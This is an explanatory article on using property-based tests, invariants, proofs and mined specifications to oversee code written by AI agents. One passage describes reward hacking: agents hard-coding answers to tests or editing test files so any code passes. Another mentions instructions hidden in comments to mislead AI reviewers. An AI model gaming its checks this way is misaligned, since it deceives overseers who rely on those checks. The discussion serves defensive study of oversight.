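# Property-based testing and invariant checking as oversight for code-writing agents

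## Properties, invariants and proofs: the basic ideas

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that a program's output must always obey, and a tool runs the program on many automatically generated inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Formal verification starts from the same kind of rule but uses a mathematical proof to show that it holds for every input. Both methods are decades old, but they matter more now because of coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to finish a task. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, as Philipp observes in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), so the decision to accept or reject their work depends more on automated checks.

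Property-based tests, invariant checks and proofs all compare a program with a specification, a statement in ordinary or formal language of what the code must do. In *Properties for the People*, Pierce (2026) describes a specification as the set of allowed behaviours and a program as the set of behaviours it produces, so a program is correct when every behaviour it produces is allowed. The methods differ mainly in how much of the program's behaviour they examine.

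### Splitting a bill

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function `split(total, n)` that divides a sum in whole cents as evenly as possible among `n` people. The agent writes:

```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The operator `//` divides and throws the remainder away, so everyone gets the same whole number of cents. The agent adds a test:

```python
def test_split_example():
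    assert split(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
```

This is an example-based test, which compares the output for one chosen input with one expected answer. Most unit tests, the small tests programmers write for individual functions, are example-based. The agent's code passes, but `split(10, 3)` returns `[3, 3, 3]`, which pays out only 9 of the 10 cents. The code loses at least one cent whenever `n` does not divide the total exactly.

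David MacIver, who wrote the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes the general weakness of tests that check particular examples in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). The name of his example test claims that a project accepts new users up to its limit, but the test only adds three particular users to a project with a limit of three. A failure would refute the claim, but a pass is little evidence of anything beyond those three users. *Teralizer* (2025) gives an even smaller example, a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0. That test would still pass if the function were changed to return negative results for positive numbers.

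More examples would help, up to a point. Testing `split(10, 3)` would reveal the missing cent, but the tester would have to write down the expected answer, and three answers are correct because the request didn't specify who gets the extra cent. A test that requires `[4, 3, 3]` would reject a correct function that returns `[3, 3, 4]`. This would be a false alarm, where a check rejects code that the specification allows.

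A property gets round both difficulties. It is a statement about a program's behaviour that must hold for every valid input, and it can describe a right answer without spelling one out. For `split` there are three:

- The shares add up to the total.
- There are `n` shares.
- No two shares differ by more than one cent.

Each property rules out a wrong answer that satisfies the other two. For 10 cents and three people, `[10]` violates only the second property, `[10, 0, 0]` only the third, and the agent's `[3, 3, 3]` only the first. Together, the three properties determine the answer except for the order of the shares. Because no two whole-number shares differ by more than one, every share is either q or q + 1 for some whole number q. Say that k people get the larger share, with k smaller than n. The total is then nq + k, so q must be the quotient of the total divided by n, and k must be the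 remainder.

A single property does not usually specify correct behaviour completely. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function and a test that its output is in order. A function that loses some of the elements can pass that test. Catching the error requires a second property, that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

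### The same check as a property-based test

In code, as Pierce puts it, a property is an ordinary function from test inputs to true or false. With Hypothesis the three properties of `split` fit into one short test:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(0, 1_000_000),
       n=st.integers(1, 100))
def test_split(total, n):
    shares = split(total, n)
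    assert sum(shares) == total
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The lines that begin with `@given` set up the generator, the part of a property-based test that produces inputs. Hypothesis calls a generator a "strategy". The generator here draws a total between 0 and a million cents and a number of people between 1 and 100. The three `assert` lines are the oracle, the part that decides whether an output is acceptable. Hypothesis runs the test on 100 random inputs by default, according to its *Quickstart*. An input on which an assertion fails is a counterexample to the property.

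A hundred draws are enough to find this fault. If the tool picked pairs evenly from those ranges, the number of people would divide the total exactly in about one draw in nineteen, and the chance of that happening in all hundred draws is practically zero.

The first counterexample may well be an ugly one, say a total of 683,214 cents among 57 people. Hypothesis does not report it in that form. It first shrinks the input: it looks for simpler values that still make the test fail, and for whole numbers Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* gives the direction as towards zero. For the agent's function the search ends here:

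```
Falsifying example: test_split(
    total=1,
    n=2,
)
```

The shrunken counterexample splits one cent between two people, and both get nothing. Lowering either number makes the failure disappear, since a total of 0 splits correctly among any number of people and a single person always receives the full amount. Someone reading the failure report can more or less see the bug from this example. Shrinking also helps with less artificial code. In the Increment essay, MacIver recounts a test of Argon2, a library that scrambles passwords for safe storage, that varied six inputs. In the shrunken counterexample, five inputs had their smallest values and the sixth, the output length, was 513. The failure went away at 512. The cause was a fixed-size buffer in the underlying C code.

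Bugs similar to the `split` bug turn up in published software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent write Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages. One function it tested, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services, splits a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into chunks. The agent tested the property that the chunks should recombine into the original, and the test failed because the function kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers acknowledged the bug and merged a patch.

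The technique goes back to Claessen and Hughes (2000), who in *QuickCheck* presented a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. They described it as a combination of two fairly old ideas, random testing and the use of a specification as the oracle. Their first examples were laws about reversing lists. When they deliberately wrote one of the laws wrongly, the tool found two short lists that refuted it after a single test. Shrinking came from an early user, Andy Gill, who had found some counterexamples too large to understand. Programmers have since ported QuickCheck to more than a dozen languages. Hypothesis began as one of these ports, and MacIver (2015), in *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, presented it as QuickCheck with an interface natural to Python. It now has over 4 million downloads a week by Pierce's figures, and in a 2023 survey more than 5% of Python users used it. MacIver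 has since moved to the testing company Antithesis, which in 2026 released Hegel, a family of libraries that run Hypothesis internally to support other languages, beginning with Rust.

### From a sample to every input

Written out in full, a property-based test examines a claim of this form, which Naziri and colleagues state for a program f with inputs drawn from a set X:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

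A property-based test checks the claim that, for all inputs x, if the precondition holds of x, then the property P holds of x and the program's output. A precondition is what must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition is what the function then guarantees when it finishes. For `split`, the input x is the pair (total, n), the precondition is that total is at least 0 and n is at least 1, and the postcondition is the three properties joined by "and". `split(10, 0)` crashes with a division by zero, but the crash does not count against the function because n = 0 violates the precondition. In the test above, the lower limits on the two generators enforce the precondition.

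A test checks this claim only on a sample of inputs. Suppose `split` fails only when the total is exactly 777,777 cents. If a run draws 100 totals uniformly from a million possible values, it has about one chance in ten thousand of hitting that total, so Hypothesis would almost certainly report a pass.

A proof covers the whole claim at once. Here is a corrected function, where `divmod` returns both the quotient q and the remainder r:

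```python
def split(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
    return [q + 1] * r + [q] * (n - r)
```

By the definition of division, total = nq + r, with r at least 0 and less than n. The function returns r shares of q + 1 and n − r shares of q. That makes n shares, and no two of them differ by more than one. Their sum is r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r, which is the total. This proves that the function is correct for every total and every number of people, including the 777,777 cents. The same argument fails for the agent's version because its shares sum to nq, which is r less than the total. In practice, a verifier, a program that checks proofs about code, applies this reasoning to the code itself.

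The proof covers only what the three properties require. Without the third property, a function that charges the entire bill to the first person would also have a valid proof.

### Invariants, and checks inside the running program

Some rules concern a whole system over time rather than the result of one call. An invariant is a property that must stay true throughout a run or across every operation, such as "no balance is negative". Suppose an app for flatmates uses `split`. For each bill, the app credits the payer with the total and debits each participant's share. The balances of all the flatmates should add up to zero, whatever bills come in and in whatever order. With the agent's `split`, a 10-cent bill among three people credits 10 cents and debits 9, so the total is off by a cent from then on. Checking the invariant would expose the fault even if nobody had tested `split` on its own.

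Rules of this kind suit software that handles money. The Hypothesis tutorial gives "money never gets lost" as an example of a property for a sequence of transactions. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in which an AI assistant generated a banking system's code from a specification, acknowledges that conservation rules are "unusually well suited" to its method. Success with a ledger is therefore weak evidence about how the method would work on a search engine or a user interface, where no comparable quantity has to balance.

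A programmer can also place a property inside the program as a runtime assertion. With `assert sum(shares) == total` just before `split` returns, the program checks every real bill and stops at the first bad one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes how the same postconditions can serve as runtime checks, as tests and as the goal of a proof. Runtime assertions detect violations only on the paths that a run happens to take, a limitation that *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* notes about its own assertions. The assertion in `split` won't fail until a real group splits a bill unevenly, and then the program halts in front of a user.

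### Effort and coverage

The four kinds of check lie roughly on one scale, from cheap and narrow to expensive and complete.

| Check | What it covers for `split` | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | One pair, such as (100, 4) | An input and its right answer |
| Property-based test | 100 generated pairs per run, or as many as the user sets | The properties and a generator |
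| Runtime assertion | Every pair that comes up in use, at the moment it comes up | The properties, and a little running time on each call |
| Proof | Every pair that the precondition allows | A formal specification, a proof and a verifier |

Runtime assertions fit the scale least well. They take less work than a property-based test because they need no generator, and over a year of use they may check far more inputs, but only those that users happened to send.

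In practice people use several of these on the same code. For hardware circuits, Claessen and Hughes described the sensible order of writing the property, testing it for obvious bugs, and only then calling a theorem prover, which could take a long time on something like a 32-bit multiplier. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that Amazon's cloud business divides the work in a similar way. Its engineers used property-based testing throughout the development of a storage system, and the company makes the "significant investment" of a proof for critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls who may access what.

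Agents may be reducing the human time needed for proof, the most laborious kind of checking. Philipp had agents write and verify FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, with about six hours of human supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only, and the proof showed that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows, not that it encrypts correctly.

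The scale also depends on the assumption that nobody shaped the code around the check. That assumption is unsafe with coding agents because of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the measure of success without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule itself is flawed from cases where the environment lets the agent get round it, and acknowledges that the line between them is fuzzy. With `split`, an example of the first is a function that always returns `[25, 25, 25, 25]`, which passes the example-based test. An example of the second is an agent editing the test so that any function passes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents both hard-coding solutions to the tests that check their work and exploiting the tests themselves. Generated inputs make the hard-coded answer useless, since the agent cannot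 list in advance the pairs that Hypothesis will draw, but they don't help against an agent with permission to change the test file.

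## What human reviewers and ordinary tests let through

Before a change to a program reaches users, a colleague usually reads it and example-based tests run on it. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits into the main code. Properties and proofs are worth the effort only if they stop faults that both the reviewer and the tests miss.

### What reviewers find

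Careful reading can catch many defects. In the 1970s IBM introduced formal inspections, which ran in stages from planning to follow-up. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspection of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while unit tests found 8. In later experiments, reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and changing the inspection procedure made almost no difference.

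Most teams now review more lightly, with few reviewers, short discussions and quick approvals. Serious faults get past these reviews. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS, and 239 security defects that had escaped review. The two numbers come from separate searches, one through reviews and one through bug reports, so they can't be combined into a detection rate.

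To measure a rate, researchers can plant the faults themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality. Of 71 attempts with a usable result, 28 ended with the fault repaired:

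| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Further checking stayed general, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the fault, but the participant did not notice | 5 |
| The participant recognised the fault but did not repair it | 4 |
| The participant repaired the fault | 28 |

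In one task, the agent had to compute a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their attention also seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, they repaired 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they repaired 1 of 11, although only six people were in that group. If the pattern holds, people reviewing an agent that is usually right may miss many of its silent defects.

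The figure of 28 out of 71 doesn't measure professional review, because most participants called themselves intermediate programmers and the tasks were single functions. Success ranged from 17% among beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers, and from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. Still, in the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, making it the most common one.

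### Review at the speed of agents

Reviewers also have more to read. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent. Those projects added 281% more new lines in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. The paper also cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. One programmer whose account appears in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

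In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' requests got a review slightly more often, 71% against 65%. The two groups differed more in who reviewed them. Among reviewed requests, humans alone handled 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones, and AI reviewers took part in the rest. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, for instance to fix a formatting error.

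Distrust does not seem to change how people check code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written requests less at first than human-written ones, but the range of checks they reported was largely the same for both.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, concludes that people should stop reviewing routine changes. Review used to be one person's independent check on another's work. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look consistent but contain errors nobody would see by reading. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too long. Reviewers' capacity also doesn't grow with the agents' output, so the queue lengthens and reviews become more hurried. Monperrus would have independent agents review the code and call in people only when those agents are uncertain or the change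 is risky.

The essay contains no new data. Its claim that human review gives no genuine assurance is too strong, since even the mostly non-expert participants in the planted-fault study repaired about two faults in five. Monperrus concedes that a language model reviewer may silently approve a change where a person would admit doubt, and that a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may share its blind spots. As a remedy, Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several different agents. A malicious contributor could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment, and Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this.

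Some replies accept the point about line-by-line reading but disagree about what is left for people to do. Drawing on experience running such a pipeline, Crosley writes in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that people's work shifts from inspecting code to taking responsibility for the intent behind it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks that deciding whether to trust code is now the hard part of engineering, and calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now". By October, Osmani and two co-authors were describing how the team behind the coding agent Claude Code reviews its own work. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they call the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for the questions of what could go wrong and which check, automated or human, would catch it.

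Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches (sets of edits) for the web framework Django. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write its own tests. All 90 patches had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models accepted these wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews, and even the best of the nine combinations of model and effort level accepted 45% of them. The models rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews.

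Monperrus is right about the price, since all 810 reviews cost about $33 in model fees. The accuracy figures may understate how well the models did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request for the fix may not require the behaviour that the strict test checks. Accepting some of those patches may have been reasonable.

Knowing what the code is for seems to help AI reviewers too. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook boundary errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Four models then looked, without a specification, for five faults that depended on knowledge of a particular business, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the fault and the model. Ten planted bugs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Vaughan (2026) reports a similar shortfall in *The End of Code Review?*, where review agents together handled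 only about 40% of a benchmark of real review tasks.

### What example-based tests let through

Monperrus argues for agents partly by citing their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark on which the best agents resolve more than 80% of tasks. Each task is a real issue (a bug report or request) from a Python project on GitHub. An agent resolves it by producing a patch that passes tests written by the project's developers, but a patch can pass those tests and still be wrong.

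Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches that three tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when fixing the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

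The researchers then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model both the agent's patch and the developers' own fix and prompts it to write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to discard unreliable ones. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

Patches that behave differently can still be correct, so the figure of nearly a third is not an error rate. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

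Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, which raises an error when code tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it was raising the error for ordinary points too. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixed ordinary points but also allowed imaginary ones. The benchmark's tests evidently didn't include an imaginary point with evaluation off. A property-based test of the rule "an imaginary coordinate always causes an error", with the evaluation setting among its generated inputs, would have failed on this patch.

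More recent work has found a larger gap. Shen and colleagues cite SWE-ABS, a strengthened version of the benchmark's tests, which rejects about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents. But stricter example tests also reject some correct patches. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their own sample, they reclassified seven "wrong" patches as correct because the failing test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as a helper function's name or a message's wording. According to OpenAI, this happens because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. The bill-splitting test that required `[4, 3, 3]` had the same flaw.

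Project maintainers, who decide what enters the code, reject still more patches. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 agent-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. They were also inconsistent, approving only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged, but METR's estimate of one half already allows for this. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figure does not describe current models or the usual back-and-forth between an author and a reviewer.

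Unlike PatchDiff, property-based tests don't need a correct fix for comparison, which nobody has when an agent writes something new. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, presents X-PBT, in which language models write property-based tests for short exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs under test, which had already passed the benchmarks' unit tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a generated property.

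MBPP+ also has held-out tests that the models writing the programs never see. Of the programs that passed those as well, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed a property. Holloway and colleagues rotated the models that wrote the properties, because a model might judge its own programs differently from others'. They concluded that such bias did not explain the failure rates.

In a manual audit of failures, 26% exposed "genuine bugs in benchmark reference solutions", the official answers that come with the exercises. People had published those answers as correct, and researchers had relied on them. However, a property can itself be wrong, so the failure rates count programs that deserve a second look, not all of which will have bugs.

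Generated properties also have gaps. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied the same idea to two older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Between 18% and 23% of the models' solutions failed the properties outright, but the extracted properties left out 9% to 13% of the constraints in the exercises.

### Review and properties on the same code

No published experiment appears to have given the same faulty code to human reviewers and to property-based tests, so the evidence that these tests catch what reviewers miss is indirect. People miss many planted faults, and property-based tests find faults that example-based tests miss, but the two results come from different programs with different faults.

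The refund task suggests what a direct comparison might find. A suitable property is that adding a charge and an equal refund leaves the balance unchanged. A tool that generated amounts to test this property would find a violation at the first amount above zero and report a clear failure. That report would have helped in attempts like the five where participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

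Property-based testing would have helped less in the 29 attempts where participants never tested a specific risk, because a person who never thought to test a refund might not think to write a property about refunds either. Once the property exists, it applies just as strictly to every later change, even if the agent's last ten changes were correct.

### What only a reader can find

Suppose the flatmates who share bills had agreed to pay in proportion to their income. The corrected `split` would then be the wrong function, even though it has all three of its properties and a proof. An executable check compares code with a written rule, so it cannot reveal that the rule is wrong or that another rule is missing. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of agent-built applications in which omitted or misunderstood requirements caused a substantial share of failures.

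A reviewer may know things that nobody wrote down. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) points out that the real purpose of a change can depend on offline discussions, a project's past conventions or what its maintainers expect. It says that unit tests are easy to run at scale but cover only a small part of what people want, while expert review is faithful to what people want but impossible to scale.

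Design is also hard to express as a property of outputs. An agent might write a second version of `split` when the project already has one. Both return correct shares, but the project now has two functions to maintain. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Monperrus accepts that people should judge architecture, but argues that reviewers of individual pull requests seldom do, and that this work belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. Monperrus would likewise settle ethical questions, such as whether collecting more data about users violates their privacy, when the requirements are written and again after release.

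People who review an agent's properties and leave the code to the machine usually have much less to read, but they can approve a wrong property as easily as a wrong line of code. In an experiment with 86 Python programmers, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, with similar confidence in both. Poor explanations alongside the assertions lowered their accuracy and raised their confidence.

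## Finding properties in existing code and its runs

Few programs come with their properties written down. Specification mining infers likely properties from existing material, such as the code, its documentation or recordings of its runs. These properties are guesses about what the program should do, based in large part on what it does now.

Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues introduced the best-known method, dynamic invariant detection, in a 1998 technical report. Their 2001 journal article, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describes Daikon, the tool that implements it. Daikon runs a program many times and reports rules that held on every run.

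### How Daikon works

Daikon's procedure has five steps:

1. It adds instructions to the program that record the values of the variables each time a function starts or returns. For `split`, a record holds `total`, `n` and the list of shares.
2. It computes further values from the recorded ones. From a list of numbers, it computes the length, the sum, the smallest and largest elements, and the elements at each end.
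3. It fills in a fixed set of templates with these values, up to three at a time. The templates include x = y, x ≤ y, y = ax + b and "all elements of the list are equal".
4. It checks each candidate rule against the records and discards it at the first contradiction.
5. It reports the surviving rules that are unlikely to have survived by chance.

The number of candidate properties is large. In one test program, Daikon had an average of 71 values at each point, and 71 values form 57,155 different sets of three. Most candidates fail within a few records, so the running time depends mainly on the few that survive.

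In the last step, Daikon calculates the probability that a rule would hold in the records by chance. Suppose x can take 200 equally likely values, one of which is 0, but 0 never appears in the records. The probability of this is (1 − 1/r)^s, where r is the number of possible values and s is the number of records. After 100 records it is about 61%, so Daikon doesn't report the rule x ≠ 0. After 1,000 records it is about 0.7%, below the 1% limit that Ernst and colleagues used in their experiments, so Daikon reports the rule. They warn that this probability does not measure how likely a rule is to hold for all inputs. The calculation assumes random data, and the inputs in a test suite are seldom random.

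Daikon was first tried on programs from a textbook that gives a formal specification for each one. One program adds up the n elements of an array. From runs on 100 random arrays, Daikon recovered the specified postcondition, that the result equals the sum of the array. It also found that n equals the array's length, which the program needs but the textbook had left out. But it also reported that n is between 7 and 13, because all the test arrays had lengths in that range.

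### Mining the bill splitter

Suppose the tests for the agent's original `split` use only bills that divide exactly, such as 100 cents among four people, 90 among three, and 12 among six. The candidate rule "n is smaller than every share" holds for the first two bills but fails for the third, where six people pay 2 cents each. The rules that hold for every bill include that there are `n` shares, that they add up to the total, and that they are all equal.

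The last rule is false of correct code, since three people cannot pay 10 cents in equal whole shares. But the corrected `split` returns the same lists as the faulty one for these bills, so both versions yield the same rules. If someone turned the rules into property-based tests, the faulty version would fail the test of the sum, and the corrected version would fail the test of equal shares. The recordings give no reason to prefer one of these two rules to the other.

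More varied runs help only if the code is right. This table shows which rules survive when the tests include uneven bills:

| Candidate rule | Exact bills only, either version | Uneven bills added, corrected version | Uneven bills added, faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are `n` shares | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The shares add up to the total | Survives | Survives | Contradicted |
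| All shares are equal | Survives | Contradicted | Survives |
| No share is larger than the one before it | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Testing the corrected version with the uneven bills eliminates the false rule, but testing the faulty version with them eliminates the true rule and keeps the false one. The faulty code then passes every remaining rule, because thorough testing of wrong code yields rules that accurately describe its fault.

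The rule in the last row still holds because the corrected code happens to put the larger shares first. Nobody asked for that order, so a test based on the rule would raise false alarms.

A false rule can still reveal a case the tests missed. A reviewer who sees "all shares are equal" can infer that no test tried an uneven bill. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives a similar example. Daikon reported that a program's stack never contained a null (empty) element, but only because the test suite never added one.

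### From separate miners to language models

Other tools mine rules about the order of operations, such as opening a file before reading it. Ammons, Bodik and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, observed programs as they ran and summarised the frequent patterns of calls as state machines. They assumed that a working program is debugged well enough to give strong hints of the correct rules. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, summarises this assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior". An expert then examines and refines the mined rules, and verification tools use them to find violations.

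The assumption is reasonable for software that has been used for years, but some rules mined from it are still wrong. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) points out that generalising from observations is unsound and that existing tools commonly infer false specifications. Someone has to separate the correct invariants from the incorrect ones before using the correct ones as test oracles, as Staats, Hong and colleagues note in *Understanding User Understanding*.

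A program checker can do part of that sorting by trying to prove each rule. Ernst and colleagues report that one could prove over 95% of the rules that Daikon found in a set of Java programs. A proof shows that a rule isn't an accident of the test suite, but the code can still be wrong. For example, "all shares are equal" can be proved for the faulty `split`.

Researchers also mined properties from sources other than runs. In *Static Specification Inference Using Predicate Mining*, Ramanathan, Grama and Jagannathan inferred a procedure's preconditions from what must hold whenever a program calls it. For example, if every caller of `split` first checks that `n` is at least 1, that is probably a precondition. Naziri and colleagues list tools that mined documentation (Toradocu), existing tests (MR-Scout) and the names and parameters of deep learning functions (DeepREL). Each tool worked with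 one source and one class of programs, and adapting it to another meant rebuilding much of it.

A language model can read all of these sources. Maaz and colleagues tested Python packages with an agent that reads the code, its comments and documentation, and its callers. The prompt restricts the agent to properties explicitly claimed for the code. When Naziri and colleagues ran that agent on ten programs, including databases and compilers, 78% of its tests checked a property stated in the documentation.

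Unlike recorded runs, documentation can describe behavior that differs from what the code does. If the documentation of `split` says that the shares add up to the total, a test of that property will fail on the faulty version, however many recorded runs violate it. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to C and C++ libraries. In its system, LISA, one model writes sequences of calls to the library, and a stronger one inserts invariants based on the documentation. When the researchers put historical bugs back into the libraries, LISA detected nine more of them than an earlier tool based on language models. A failure can also mean that the model's invariant is wrong, so LISA presents each failure as a possible bug for a developer to confirm.

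### Replacing the templates with a model

Daikon's templates can't express a rule that depends on a project's own functions. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) also checks candidate rules against runs, but uses a language model to propose them. Its tool, Oca, prompts the model for up to five rules at the start and end of each method (a function that belongs to a class). Oca removes rules that are trivial or do not compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the existing tests. It then reports every rule that the tests exercised and never contradicted.

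One of the methods examined, from the Java framework Spring, converts a collection of values to another type. Oca found that if the value already has an acceptable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon reported only that the method does not change one internal field.

Two of the researchers judged the accuracy of 50 rules from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them. They classified 18% of Oca's rules and 76% of Daikon's as false, meaning the rules held on the recorded runs but not in general. Running Oca on 11 projects cost about $55 in model fees.

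They also tested whether the rules could expose 25 real bugs. Each tool mined rules from the buggy version of a program without the tests that reveal the bug. The researchers then ran those tests and counted a bug as exposed if a test broke a mined rule that the fixed version obeys. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon 4. These figures assume that the right input is already known, whereas a property-based test would have to generate it.

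A rule mined from faulty code can still catch the fault if the fault is rare enough that the recorded runs don't include it. Both tools exposed such a bug in a method that computes a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The result was never negative in ordinary runs, so both tools inferred that it is at least 0. For one unusual input, a rounding error made it about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which broke the rule. Similarly, the rule "the shares add up to the total" holds in every recorded run of the faulty `split` as long as the tests use only exact bills.

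Oca's results depend somewhat on what the model is shown. With only the method's code and variables, 19,273 of its rules survived the tests across six projects. Adding a description of the surrounding class raised the number to 20,518, while adding callers, sample inputs and outputs, or the method's own documentation lowered it slightly. The number of survivors is a poor measure of quality, since trivial rules survive too. Arvan and colleagues examined ten methods closely and found that the model sometimes based its rules on the particular values in the sample runs, or on how the callers it was shown used the method. A model can therefore make the same mistake as Daikon, treating something that happened to be true in the runs as a rule.

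*SemLoc* (2026) also found that a few well-chosen rules located faults better than many mechanically generated ones. Rules written by language models ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's rules, although Daikon produced 23 times as many. The language models had an advantage because they were given the failing tests, while Daikon was given only the passing ones.

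### Weak and misled specifications

Models also write rules that are true but useless. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models to insert assertions at intermediate points of correct programs. One example program merges overlapping time intervals, which it must first sort by starting point. A good assertion checks that order and fails if the program sorts by end point instead. An assertion that the list has at least zero elements is useless because it can never fail. An assertion that the intervals don't overlap before the merge is too strong, because the merge is meant to remove overlaps.

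To measure strength, the researchers used mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate fault. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open models. The models' assertions rejected only 17% to 26% of the mutants they could have caught. Many assertions were also wrong. On average, an assertion held on 28% to 63% of the correct runs that reached it.

The researchers then trained the models on assertions that had held on every correct run and rejected at least 90% of the relevant mutants. Training raised the share of mutants rejected to between 68% and 78%. Correctness improved less, and even the best model's assertions failed on about a fifth of correct runs. Newer models may do better without such training, but the test is worth copying. Anyone with a trusted version of a program can make mutants of it and check whether a mined property rejects them.

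A weak specification allows correct behaviour but fails to exclude the fault. For `split`, "there are `n` shares" is weak, because both the faulty and the corrected versions satisfy it. A misled specification describes what the faulty code does, such as "every share is `total // n`", which the corrected `split` violates. A reviewer can repair a weak specification by adding the missing property, but has to remove a misled one because it will reject the fix.

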